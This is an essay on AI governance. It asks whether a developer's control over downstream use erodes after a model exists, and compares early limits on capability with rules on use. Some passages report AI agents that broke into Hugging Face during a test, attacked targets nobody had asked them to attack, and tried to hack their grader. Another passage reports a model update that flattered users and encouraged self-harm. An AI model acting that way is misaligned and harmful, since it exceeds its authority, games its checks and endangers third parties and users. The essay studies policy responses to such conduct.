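# Does a developer's say over downstream use erode once a capability exists?

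## What a developer's say over use consists of

An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on numbers learned in training rather than on rules a programmer wrote. Training the most capable models costs hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) puts the number of firms doing it in the United States at five to ten. Far more people use these models than train them. Companies build them into products, governments buy access to them, and individuals ask them questions. The organisation that trains a model is its developer, and anything someone else does with the model is downstream use.

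Developers try to limit downstream use, mostly through acceptable-use policies, the contract or licence terms that list what users may not do with a model. Governments also write rules. People disagree about when such limits have to be in place. One common stance, "build now, govern use later", is that developers should build capable models and that harmful uses should be limited once the models exist.

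That plan needs someone who can still impose limits at the later date. If that is the developer, its say over use consists of four powers. It can set terms for who may use the model and for what. It can see how the model is used by keeping and reviewing records of requests and responses. It can stop use by closing an account or withdrawing the model. And it can change the product by retraining the model or adding safeguards, which are the training, filters and monitoring meant to stop a model from helping with prohibited uses. All four powers count for little if the user can easily get the same thing elsewhere.

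### From the developer to the police force

In a hypothetical case, a developer trains a model called Heron and lets a cloud company rent out access to it. A software firm pays for that access and builds a program that turns body-camera recordings into draft police reports. A police force buys the program.

Real chains are similar. Axon, the American maker of Tasers and body cameras, sells a report-writing tool called Draft One. It runs on the same technology as ChatGPT, whose developer is OpenAI, and Axon built it on Microsoft's cloud, according to Microsoft's *Axon enhances public safety and cuts report-writing time in half* (2024).

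Before anyone else is involved, Heron's developer holds all four powers. It writes the terms, can log every request, can turn a customer away, and decides what the model learns to refuse. But even at this stage, it doesn't know how the model will be used. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) describes how developers know their models' limitations and typical failures but not how others will use them, while users know the use but may not know the failures. No one therefore controls the whole chain from development to use.

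When a cloud company hosts a model, the developer begins to share its powers with the host. The host adds its own terms. Microsoft, for example, forbids customers of its AI services to use them for facial recognition by or for a state or local police department in the United States, whether or not the model's developer agrees. The host also takes over most of the monitoring. Microsoft tells customers that their prompts and outputs are not available to OpenAI. Authorised Microsoft employees review material that its monitoring system has flagged, and approved customers can have this human review switched off, although automated review may continue.

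The arrangement at AWS, Amazon's cloud business, separates setting terms from seeing use even more sharply. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, requires human review of what customers do with Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 as a condition of access. According to AWS's *Data retention*, AWS carries out the review and does not share the content with the developer. A customer whose settings forbid the review gets an error message instead of an answer, unless AWS has granted an exemption. Who sees customers' data can change without any change to a model. An earlier version of *Data retention* described a setting, compulsory for certain models, that allowed AWS to pass customers' data to the developers.

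The power to stop use also moves to the host. Under *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS may look for breaches of its own terms and the developers' terms, and it can suspend a customer who breaks them or fails to answer its questions. Unless its contract gives it more power, Heron's developer can stop the software firm only by asking the host to cut it off or by pulling Heron from the host altogether, which would cut off every other customer there too. The developer can still issue a new version of Heron, and the host can put its own filters around whatever version it serves.

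The software firm writes a contract with the police force, can end that contract, and can see whatever use its program records. It also has considerable power to change the product. An Axon manager told Murphy and O'Brien (2024), in *Cops are using AI to write reports*, that the company had "more knobs and dials" than an ordinary ChatGPT user, and that it turned down the model's "creativity" to keep drafts close to the facts. The host may require some of this work. Microsoft's code of conduct, for example, requires customers to put technical controls on their applications' inputs and outputs.

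The police force comes last and decides the most about actual use. In 2024, after local prosecutors advised caution, Oklahoma City's police limited Draft One to minor incidents without arrests. The police chief of Lafayette, Indiana, let officers use it on any kind of case. Both cities had the same product, and each department decided whether to use it for murder reports as well as traffic reports. A force can also see all of its own use and stop it at will. It cannot retrain the model, though an officer can rewrite any draft.

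Heron's developer therefore has full control over the model but only weak, indirect control over what the police do with it. It could prohibit felony reports in its policy, but compliance would depend on the host, the firm and the police force, and they would hold any evidence of a breach.

### Whether the user can go elsewhere

Suppose the developer does learn of a breach and persuades the host to cut off the software firm. If a rival model drafts police reports equally well, the firm switches to it and the police keep using AI to draft reports, even though each of the developer's four powers has worked as intended.

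How easily a user can replace a model depends partly on how far behind the alternatives are. In November 2025 the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) put the lag between the leading closed models and the best downloadable models at less than one year, and found that it had shortened over time. It also depends on the task. Drafting a report from a recording does not require the best model, and Murphy and O'Brien named two start-ups already selling products similar to Draft One. A user who needs an ability that only one model has is in a much weaker position until another model has it.

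A developer also has more say over customers who would find it hard to switch to another model. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025), a study of AI supply chains, notes that developers who bundle their models with tools and specialised features can lock in the firms that build on them. This gives a developer leverage over an established customer with a product to keep running, but little over someone who has not yet picked a model, as may well be true of someone planning serious misuse.

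### Hosted and open-weight models

Heron is a hosted model, which means it runs on computers that the developer or its cloud partner controls, and users reach it over a network. Users never hold the model weights, the learned numbers that make up the trained model. With an open-weight model, anyone may download the weights and then run or alter the model, and this changes all four powers.

| Power | Hosted model | Open-weight model, once downloaded |
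|---|---|---|
| Set terms | Accepting them is a condition of access | A licence still applies, but the holder can run the model in breach of it |
| See use | The developer or host can log and review requests | The holder can run the model privately, with no central record |
| Stop use | The developer or host can close an account or withdraw the model | The developer can try to halt new downloads; existing copies go on working |
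| Change the product | The developer or host can replace the version that users reach | The holder can ignore updates, remove safeguards and retrain the model |

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside evaluators then found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month. Filters supplied with such a model don't make up for the inability to withdraw it, because a user who holds the weights can switch them off. The lack of central control also lets outside researchers study and adapt these models, which is a large part of the case for releasing them.

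When a developer releases a model's weights, the licence is the only control that goes with them. Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, examined the policies of 30 developers, 12 of which had openly released the weights of their main models, so developers commonly forbid uses even where they cannot monitor them. But Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, point out that anyone with a copy can repurpose the model and pass it on without the developer's cooperation or knowledge. To enforce the licence, the developer must first discover the breach and identify who committed it.

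Some arrangements fall in between. Klyman notes that the German developer Aleph Alpha supplied weights to customers to run on their own premises without publishing them. In that arrangement, the developer knows who has the model and can sue over a breach, but it can't automatically see how the model is used or shut it off. It is therefore useful to find out who holds the weights in any given deployment.

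### What counts as erosion

Erosion is the loss of one or more of the four powers after the capability exists. A power also counts as lost if the developer still formally holds it but it no longer prevents anything, because the people the developer shuts out have a substitute. Heron's developer would experience erosion if thieves copied the weights, users found a reliable way around the safeguards, or a rival published an equally good model. To show erosion, one must show that the developer had the power and later lacked it. Several other situations look similar from outside but fail that test.

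Often the developer never had the power to control downstream use. Anthropic's usage policy for the US Department of Defense was "a purely contractual limit," according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), because the company could neither see the use directly nor enforce the policy by technical means. A breach would reveal a weakness that existed when the parties signed. The remedy would be a better contract or a different technical design before delivery.

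A developer may also give up a power by choice, most clearly by publishing a model's weights, but also by dropping a prohibition to win a customer. Choice is hard to distinguish from erosion when competition drives the decision. Dropping the prohibition was a choice if the developer could have kept it and still made the sale. If the customer would instead have gone to a rival with no such rule, the condition that backs the four powers had already gone, and the concession is better read as a symptom of erosion. A developer that publishes a strong model gives up its own say and can also erode that of its competitors, because users they have banned can switch to the published model.

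Lastly, a state may overrule a developer whose powers are all intact. In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to provide service without its restrictions. The Pentagon then moved to exclude the company instead. Huamani (2026) reported in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* that one federal court found this move illegal while another upheld a parallel measure. A state could compel a developer on the day of release as easily as ten years later, so such compulsion shows more about the limits of private authority than about how that authority changes over time.

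### Rules triggered by capability, by use and by company

Laws can stand behind a developer's say or take its place, and they differ in what triggers them.

Capability-based regulation applies to a model because of what it can do, or because of a proxy such as the amount of computation used to train it. For example, the final version of California's Senate Bill 1047 of 2024 covered models that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and over $100 million worth of computing to train. Their developers would have had to submit safety plans and take reasonable care to avoid mass casualties or damage above $500 million. If Heron had crossed the threshold, the bill would have bound its developer whether or not a police force ever used the model.

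Use-based regulation applies to what someone does with a model, whatever the model is. The European Union's AI Act works this way when it attaches duties to high-risk purposes. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a firm that changes a system's intended purpose so that the system becomes high-risk takes on the legal role and duties of its provider, and the original provider must cooperate with the firm. The Act also includes a capability-based rule, which presumes that general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations pose systemic risk.

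Entity-based regulation applies to a developer because of the kind of company it is. Ball and Ramakrishnan propose a trigger such as annual spending on AI research and development. They argue that computation is a poor and worsening proxy, citing OpenAI's o1-mini, a small 2024 model that beat many leading models at coding but would almost certainly have fallen below California's threshold. Their approach would also cover conduct that isn't tied to a single model, such as how a company protects its algorithmic secrets.

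The choice of trigger affects who has to hold the evidence. A regulator can ask a developer about training computation or research spending because the developer has the figures, though it may dispute how to count them. A rule about use needs someone who can observe the use, and in Heron's chain that is the host, the software firm or the police. If the weights are public, the user may be the only one who can observe it.

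### Judging whether a rule works

A rule can be passed without being enforced, and the same five questions apply to a statute, a regulator's order or a developer's own policy.

1. Is the rule in force?
2. Has anyone applied it to a named party?
3. Did that party obey the order or pay the penalty?
4. Did conduct change?
5. How long did it take?

Senate Bill 1047 fails the first question because the governor vetoed it in September 2024. Developers' policies usually pass the first question, but the second is hard to answer because, as Klyman found, developers rarely disclose how they enforce their policies. A developer that doesn't disclose this may be enforcing its policy vigorously or not at all.

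The third and fourth questions can have different answers. If a law banned AI-drafted reports in felony cases, one police force might pay a fine and keep drafting reports with AI because it decided the time saved was worth the money. Another might stop before any official wrote to it, so the law would have changed its conduct without leaving a penalty to count. Such deterrence is real but difficult to prove, because the force might have stopped for other reasons.

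The fifth question matters more for AI than for most products. If downloadable models trail the leading ones by less than a year, a three-year case against one company may end with an order about an ability that many others already offer.

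## The case for setting limits before a capability is built

If a case against one company takes three years and rivals catch up in less than one, the obvious alternative is for developers and governments to set limits on a dangerous capability before anyone trains a model that has it. Supporters of this approach disagree considerably about what the limits should be. Some want a treaty that halts the most advanced training, while others would be content with requiring developers to pass certain tests before each new training run.

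### Collingridge's dilemma

The idea is much older than today's AI. Collingridge (1980), in *The social control of technology*, argued that attempts to control a new technology tend to come either too early or too late. Wikipedia's *Collingridge dilemma* (2016) reproduces the explanation that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen", and that by the time the need is apparent, change is "expensive, difficult, and time-consuming".

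The early difficulty is a lack of knowledge. A young technology is still changing, and according to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, its effects become evident only as firms turn it into products, sell it widely and integrate it into the economy. The later difficulty is a lack of power. Suppose that police forces have drafted their reports with Heron, the hypothetical model of the previous section, for five years. They have let clerks go, and courts have come to expect quick paperwork. Heron's developer can still withdraw the model, but doing so would now disrupt the courts far more than it would have at first, so the developer will hesitate.

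With AI, a developer can also lose control before anyone depends on the technology. If thieves copy Heron's weights in its first week, the developer loses its say over those copies before the police have started using the model.

Advocates of early limits often quote Collingridge, but the dilemma only partly supports them, because people who can't foresee the harm can't say which capability to forbid. Collingridge advised putting less effort into prediction and making reversible decisions, so that people keep some control over a technology even when it is widely used. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, complain that writers cite the dilemma without engaging closely with the rest of the argument. A developer that followed the advice would worry less about training a model than about publishing its weights, because it can delete a model it has kept to itself.

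### The argument step by step

For AI, the strongest version of the argument needs six premises.

1. Before a capability exists, only a few organisations are in a position to build it, and they could decline to, or meet conditions first.
2. Once it exists, the developer's say over use weakens, because users get round the safeguards, copies of the weights spread or rivals build the same thing.
3. Some of the harms that follow would be too large or too lasting for anyone to put right afterwards.
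4. People can foresee enough about those harms to decide in advance what to limit.
5. An early limit will hold, because developers keep to it or because someone can make them.
6. Avoiding such harms is worth giving up some of the benefits, or waiting longer for them.

If all six premises are true, limits should be in place before a developer builds the capability. The first five are empirical and the sixth is a value judgement. Someone who shares that value judgement can still reject the conclusion by disputing the facts, most easily by doubting that people can foresee the harms or that early limits hold.

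### Deployment and proliferation

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung et al., July 2023) is the best-known statement of this argument as applied to AI. It names three problems that make the most capable models unlike other software. The "unexpected capabilities problem" is that dangerous abilities can emerge without the developer predicting or noticing them. The "deployment safety problem" is that keeping a released model from causing harm is "a continually evolving challenge". Safeguards have to cover both the dangerous abilities the developer knows about and those it hasn't discovered, and it is hard to write a filter for an unknown ability. The "proliferation problem" is that these models can spread quickly, which makes it difficult to hold anyone accountable for them.

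Anderljung and colleagues thought rules for particular sectors could be valuable but would probably miss some of the most severe risks. They therefore concluded that regulators should act during development as well as at release and afterwards.

Rules about downstream use don't cover what a model does while its developer is testing it. In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. No customer was misusing anything, so no acceptable-use policy applied. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes agents attacking targets that nobody had asked them to attack and trying to hack the program that graded them. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, but says that similar, less severe incidents had happened there too. Leicht's *AI Is Not A Product* had already argued that rules for products don't reach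 models a company runs internally, and that policy should target the companies, data and computing power that go into AI. The incident is good evidence for rules that apply before release, but weaker evidence for rules that apply before training, because better isolation during the test might have been enough to prevent it.

The security specialist Bruce Schneier more recently argued that limits imposed after a capability exists do not work. *The Anthropic “Fable” Saga Proves* (Schneier, 2026) responds to the June 2026 export-control order that led Anthropic to shut off its Fable model for everyone. In Schneier's view, banning one model can only briefly delay the problem, since other developers are only months behind. They may not even need a better model, because much of what a model can do depends on its harness, the ordinary software that gives the model tools and controls its use. After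 Anthropic announced in April that its Mythos model was exceptionally good at finding security flaws, other programmers hurried to build harnesses that would get similar results from other models. A company in Prague used a much smaller and cheaper model to reproduce the few results that outsiders could check.

This supports the claim that a developer's say weakens once a capability exists, and it suggests that this can begin with the announcement. But it also points to a problem with limits on training. The Prague company got its results from a better harness, so a rule about training the largest models would not have stopped it. Anyone who wants to act before a capability exists also has to account for capabilities that people can assemble from models already in circulation.

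Schneier doesn't conclude that developers should stop. The delay would be useful if societies used it to agree on what to do, but Schneier sees no body able to organise that. Schneier instead calls for public funding of open-source models and harnesses that give up some power for safety.

### Structured access

Under a milder version of the view, developers may build the capability as long as they never hand it over. In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) proposed that developers offer "controlled, arm's length interactions" with their systems and keep the software to themselves. The developer must restrict what people do with the system and stop them from escaping the restrictions by altering the system or working out how to copy it. Shevlane thought both were easiest through the cloud, and hosted models now work roughly this way.

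Under structured access, people who want to build first get the capability, and the public gets its safe uses. People who want limits first get one early decision, because the developer must decide before release to keep the weights. Structured access also comes close to what Collingridge recommended. OpenAI could return to an earlier version of GPT-4o when the new one misbehaved because it had kept control of the model.

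How well controlling access works depends on whether the developer can tell safe uses from dangerous ones, because it has to recognise a request as dangerous before it can refuse it on those grounds. Leicht gives the example of a model that tutors children very well. The same knowledge and skill at explaining would also help a criminal who wanted instruction, and nobody can easily remove the model's ability to teach criminals without also removing its ability to teach children.

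Structured access also depends on what competitors do, because people the developer turns away can go to any rival that publishes an equally good model. For the most dangerous capabilities, every developer that has them would need to adopt structured access, which is close to the kind of coordination that a limit on building them would need.

### When an early promise gives way

All of these proposals assume that a limit agreed early will last. One of the best known limits ended in February 2026, when Anthropic, according to *TIME*, scrapped its promise never to train an AI system unless it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, told *TIME* that with AI advancing so fast, the company saw little sense in binding itself alone while "competitors are blazing ahead". PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the most advanced AI development,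 quotes him in its article *The Anthropic saga exposes AI's regulatory black hole*.

PauseAI suspects that Anthropic, which raised $30 billion the same month, wanted to please investors, but PauseAI offers no evidence beyond the timing. Even if that suspicion is wrong, Kaplan's own explanation damages the case for early limits. Competition puts pressure on both early and later limits, but early ones can cost a developer far more business. A developer that forbids a use may lose the customer to a rival without that rule, while one that declines to train a model may lose all its customers to a rival that trains one.

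That same week, Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand to drop two restrictions on use, one on mass domestic surveillance and the other on fully autonomous weapons. So the company gave up a limit on what it would build but kept two limits on what a customer could do, the opposite of what one would expect if early limits were more durable. This is one company in one week, and the stakes in the two decisions were very different. Still, it is hard to claim that a limit is safe simply because it was set early.

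Defenders of early limits can answer that the promise failed because it bound only Anthropic. A rule that bound every competitor would remove the reason Kaplan gave. PauseAI therefore wants national laws and eventually a treaty like the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Some of the atomic scientists also hoped for international control in 1945.

Anthropic described what such an agreement would take in a June 2026 report. A real slowdown would need several leading developers "in multiple countries, agreeing to stop under the same conditions", and each would have to be able to check that the others had stopped (quoted in Goldstein, 2026, *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*). The report noted that earlier arms-control agreements took decades to build, and that "training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos". A developer that continued in secret while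 the others waited could get ahead of them. Goldstein, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, adds that the report never mentions China, without which a worldwide pause would be impossible.

Early limits may therefore hold if they bind everyone, but their supporters then have to show that someone can impose such limits before the capability exists.

### The proposals of autumn 2026

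Anthropic asked for limits again within months of dropping its promise. In the September essay, Amodei called on the industry to improve its models more slowly, with outside evaluators working inside each company to check that it keeps its commitments. Amodei wrote that pausing made little sense in 2023 because nobody could have said what to do with the extra time. Models then couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to much effect, so studying their dangers was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models have failings that researchers can study, and Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

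One answer to Collingridge's knowledge problem is for developers to build until there is something to learn from, then slow down before the models become too dangerous. But the time between those two points may be short. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents like the one in the Hugging Face attack could be capable of taking over the whole internet. Governments seldom move that fast. Amodei's earlier essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello.

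Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on November 30, set out five elements for a law:

- assessments of risk
- testing and auditing
- evaluators inside the companies
- a speed limit to prevent full "recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems build their own successors without a check
- pacing of the most advanced development

Amodei still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. The essay doesn't treat early limits as a substitute for later ones. In a passage quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei wrote that companies should remain liable for harm caused by their carelessness even if they obey the new law.

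Anthropic also delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment (how reliably it acts as its developers intend) and the security of its weights. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduced the announcement, in which Amodei called the delay very substantial for a race where American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". Kaplan had argued against this sort of unilateral step in February, but the delay shows that competition hadn't made such steps impossible. However, Anthropic chose the length of the delay and will judge for itself whether it has met the higher standard. A six-week delay is also much easier to bear than an open-ended promise.

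Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows the industry closely, objects to the strategy behind the essay. Anthropic hopes to draw other companies towards safer practices by being a leader, which means building some of the most capable models. Mowshowitz thinks this also pushes its rivals to build faster. If that is right, a short delay by Anthropic offsets only part of the acceleration it has caused.

OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day. In it, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called it imperative to keep building smarter AI but wanted limits on how capable superintelligence, AI well beyond human ability, becomes relative to people. They proposed "evolving limits" on how smart such systems get, and said developers should have to show "sufficient safeguards" before passing each threshold. Stephen Downes, a Canadian technology writer, quotes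 both principles in a piece with the same title (Downes, 2026) and calls this a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. He is right that the plan contains no permanent ceiling, but his description is a little unfair, since a developer that couldn't show adequate safeguards would have to stop. Much depends on who decides whether the safeguards are sufficient.

None of this was law yet. According to Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, American legislation had largely stalled, although the Democrats' takeover of both houses of Congress in January 2027 might revive it.

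### What a limit would measure

A limit on capability needs a number that developers can measure while they are still building. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Developers would agree on a level and promise not to pass it until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour to a certain standard. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that Pachocki also published OpenAI's own figures, even though they would help competitors.

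The calculation is simple. A model reads a text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word, and gives a probability to each possible next token. If p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_N are the probabilities that it gave to the tokens that actually came next, then

loss = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N) / N

perplexity = e^loss

with natural logarithms. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. A better model has a lower figure.

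Kaplan (2026) replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan welcomed the idea, published Anthropic's figures in return and called loss an excellent research tool, but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit. The most basic is that developers measure loss after pretraining, the first stage, when a model learns from a huge body of text. The figure therefore excludes what the model gains in the second stage, reinforcement learning, when it practises tasks such as solving problems and writing code, and rewards steer it towards better answers.

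The gains can be large. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, Kaplan compared several OpenAI models on an overall capability score that Anthropic uses. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 respectively. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

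Kaplan's second objection is that a developer could make its loss look worse without making the model any weaker. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example. A model that never used the letter Z could still be extremely capable, but it would give every token containing a Z a probability of zero, and a single zero makes the perplexity infinite. Auditors would catch that trick at once, but they might have more trouble with a developer that changed how it splits text into tokens and said it had good technical reasons.

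Third, a limit on pretraining alone would push developers to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers the riskier stage. Anthropic has evidence that faulty training exercises at that stage contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan would therefore also track how capable a model is after training, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. The first two can be tested only on a trained model. A developer can use the results to decide whether to release that model or train a stronger one, but they come too late to inform the decision to build the model being tested.

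Larsen and colleagues, who write for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, still think that a perplexity limit would do more good than harm if a reasonable outsider supervised it. Their larger worry is that researchers would go on discovering better training methods that nobody was yet allowed to use in full. Those methods could leak, or a developer could apply them all at once when the limit was lifted or broken, and make up much of the lost time. They also think it plausible that today's pretrained models are good enough for further training to turn them into AI researchers better than any human. In that case, developers would already have built the pretrained models that a limit agreed now was supposed to control.

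## The case for building first and governing use

If developers have already built the models that a limit was supposed to control, governments can still regulate how people use them. Many people think the rules should have targeted use from the start. Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), an American venture capital firm, is among the most active advocates of this view.

### Punishing conduct, whatever the tool

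Matt Perault, who heads a16z's AI policy work, argues in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* (2025) that the law should treat AI as it treats hammers, punishing the person who attacks someone with one and not its maker. He notes that American law put no duties on the protocols that carry web pages and email. People built on those protocols freely, and anyone who used them to commit a crime was still liable. By the same reasoning, fraud committed with AI is still fraud, and regulating the mathematics behind a model does not make the fraudster more liable. Perault would focus on enforcement instead, for example by training prosecutors to build cases that involve AI.

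Comparing AI to a hammer slightly understates AI's risks, because a hammer does nothing until someone swings it, and it hurts one person at a time. The firm's comparison to malware, which is software for damaging or breaking into computers, is much closer because malware can spread widely and do enormous damage. In a16z's *How Should AI Be Regulated?* (2026), a podcast episode, the firm's chief legal officer, Jai Ramaswamy, says that writing malware isn't in itself a crime in the United States, but sending it out to compromise other people's computers is. Security testers use many of the same techniques to find weaknesses before criminals do, so it is very hard to tell good code from bad by reading it.

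Martin Casado, a partner at the firm, adds that a law about development has to define what it covers, and that "there actually is no single definition for AI". Casado thinks earlier definitions already look silly, and developers can evade an outdated one. The worry is reasonable, because a limit on perplexity, as the previous section described, would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. But a16z doesn't always treat the problem as decisive. In *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation*, it suggests that Congress require developers of base models to disclose who built each model, when they released it and what it is for, with an exemption for "less powerful models". Someone would have to define a base model and decide which models are too powerful for the exemption.

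The firm's other main worry is how regulation affects small companies. Perault writes that start-ups, unlike large developers, can't assign dozens of lawyers and engineers to a complicated rule. Casado thinks uncertainty does more damage than any particular rule. In January 2026 he described an investor, normally keen on AI, who had just withdrawn an offer to a start-up for fear of future regulation. He said losing the offer would probably kill the company.

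Casado also believes that legal uncertainty keeps American companies from releasing strong open-weight models, so students, researchers and start-ups turn to Chinese ones. Casado estimates that about 80 percent of the start-ups that pitch to the firm and use an open model use a Chinese one. A Chinese developer could keep its best model to itself for six months before each release and leave those companies permanently behind. Casado admits that regulation is only part of the explanation. American developers also fear copyright suits, and companies in second place often give their technology away to catch up.

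a16z has money riding on the outcome. OpenAI is one of its investments, according to Americans for Financial Reform, a group that campaigns for tighter financial regulation. The group also counts $74 million in donations from the firm and its founders to the main political committees for cryptocurrency and AI. Leading the Future, a committee that favours rapid development and lighter rules, raised $25 million in the first quarter of 2026, and Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) traced all of it to a16z and its two founders. That doesn't make the argument wrong. It does matter for evidence like the withdrawn offer, which outsiders have no way to check.

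### Support from outside the firm

The computer scientist Andrew Ng, who has stakes in AI start-ups, compares a model to an electric motor, which can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. He would regulate the blender and the bomb, because he sees safety as "a property of the application". He thinks that making motor manufacturers liable for every machine that uses one would leave people with fewer useful machines. The Computing and Society blog discusses the comparison in its essay *How should AI be regulated?*.

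Arvind Narayanan, another computer scientist, is much more sceptical about AI than Ng but comes to a similar conclusion. He and Sayash Kapoor argue that forcing developers to make their models safe won't stop serious criminals, who can jailbreak a model (trick it into ignoring its safeguards), and that the safeguards get in the way of legitimate users. This is an argument for governing use, but it gives little support for relying on developers to do it. If safeguards can't stop a determined user, much of a developer's say over use was weak from the start, and dealing with misuse falls to the police, the courts and whoever defends the targets.

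Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher whom Willison (2024) quotes, argues that the creator of a model, like the creator of a web browser or a calculator, can't guarantee that nobody will misuse it. If the law required that guarantee, he says, only big companies with big legal departments could afford to make general-purpose tools. Howard would instead regulate AI in areas such as healthcare, criminal justice and critical infrastructure, where mistakes do the most harm.

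Libertarians tend to reach the same position for different reasons. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, advises lawmakers to check whether existing rules cover a concern before they write new ones. That advice has become more pressing for its supporters. In September, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the draft would also impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, expects the incoming Congress to want heavy regulation but points out that any bill has to survive a presidential veto, which could push legislators towards lighter rules.

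### Rules on uses and rules on conduct

Supporters of "regulate use" can mean two different things by it. Dean Ball, then a critic of most AI bills, distinguished them in a May 2024 post in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, *What GPT-4o illustrates about AI Regulation*. A use-level rule covers a particular application of AI, such as AI in classrooms. A conduct-level rule covers an act, such as theft, whatever tool the thief used. Howard's proposal is about uses, while Perault's hammer example is about conduct.

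Ball's example is the European Union's ban on AI that infers emotions at work or in education, which has exceptions for medical and safety purposes. When OpenAI demonstrated GPT-4o, one of its researchers turned on a phone camera and asked the model to guess how he was feeling. Anyone with the app might do the same in a school. A teacher may lawfully guess a pupil's mood from their face, and Ball saw no obvious reason why asking ChatGPT to do it should be illegal. Under a conduct-level rule, a school would be penalized only for misusing the answer.

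Sam Hammond, a policy analyst whose work had prompted the post, agreed in the comments that conduct-level rules were better than the European approach, but said they had little to do with his proposal to use computing thresholds to identify the leading developers for oversight. A country can both punish fraud and inspect AI laboratories. Ball had already accepted federal reporting requirements for the largest models, so the disagreement was narrower than the slogans suggest.

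### Three claims that need different evidence

Most versions of the argument claim that nobody can foresee a model's harms before people use it, that existing law covers misuse, and that rules on development do more harm than good. One of these claims can be true while the others are false.

Ramaswamy defends the claim about foresight with the history of social media, arguing that nobody could have known what to regulate in 1998, or even when Facebook was a site for college students. A commentary in Fortune (2026) applies the same reasoning to safety tests before release. It recommends continuous evaluation of systems in use because a regulator can't predict what a system will do with a tool that doesn't exist yet. This difficulty of prediction is the first half of Collingridge's dilemma, and it is hard to dispute for slow, indirect effects.

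Harms that people predicted in time to prevent would count against building first. In July 2025 Ball and Ramakrishnan wrote that advanced AI might soon bring large cyberattacks and unprecedented autonomy. A year later OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. Nobody had predicted the target or the date, but a rule requiring developers to isolate such tests properly wouldn't have depended on knowing either. Casado had said in January that regulating development might make sense if someone showed a method of development to be dangerous, for instance because it produced something impossible to contain. He added that nobody had shown this, a claim that is harder to maintain after the attack.

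If nobody can foresee harms, that is also a problem for use-level rules, because whoever writes them has to guess which uses will need rules. The claim about foresight therefore supports only conduct-level rules, or rules written after a use has become familiar.

The claim that existing law already covers AI is true of much ordinary misuse. An article in Tech Policy Press gives the example of HIPAA, an American health privacy law that predates the widespread use of algorithms in healthcare and still governs how AI tools handle patients' data. Perault says the law makes no exceptions for AI. Even so, a16z wants the Justice Department to look for gaps and accepts that Congress may have to fill them. The clearest evidence against the claim would be a case where someone did serious harm with AI and prosecutors could find no law that applied.

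Some gaps may never produce such a case. Suppose a police force is allowed to watch any body-camera recording it lawfully holds. As long as officers have to do the watching, they can get through only a small share of the recordings. With a model like Heron, adapted to analyse video, the force could search every recording for every face and work out where thousands of people had been. This might break no law, because the people who wrote the law had relied on the work taking too much time to do.

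Existing law also tends to require that a person did something wrong. The law on malware requires a sender, but no user asked OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that a system could blackmail or defraud its user, and a rule about use makes little sense when the user is the victim. Jérémie Harris, a co-founder of the AI security firm Gladstone AI, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that some of the more extreme risks come from the model itself. He called regulating such a model one use at a time a "losing game of whac-a-mole", according to the record at openparliament.ca.

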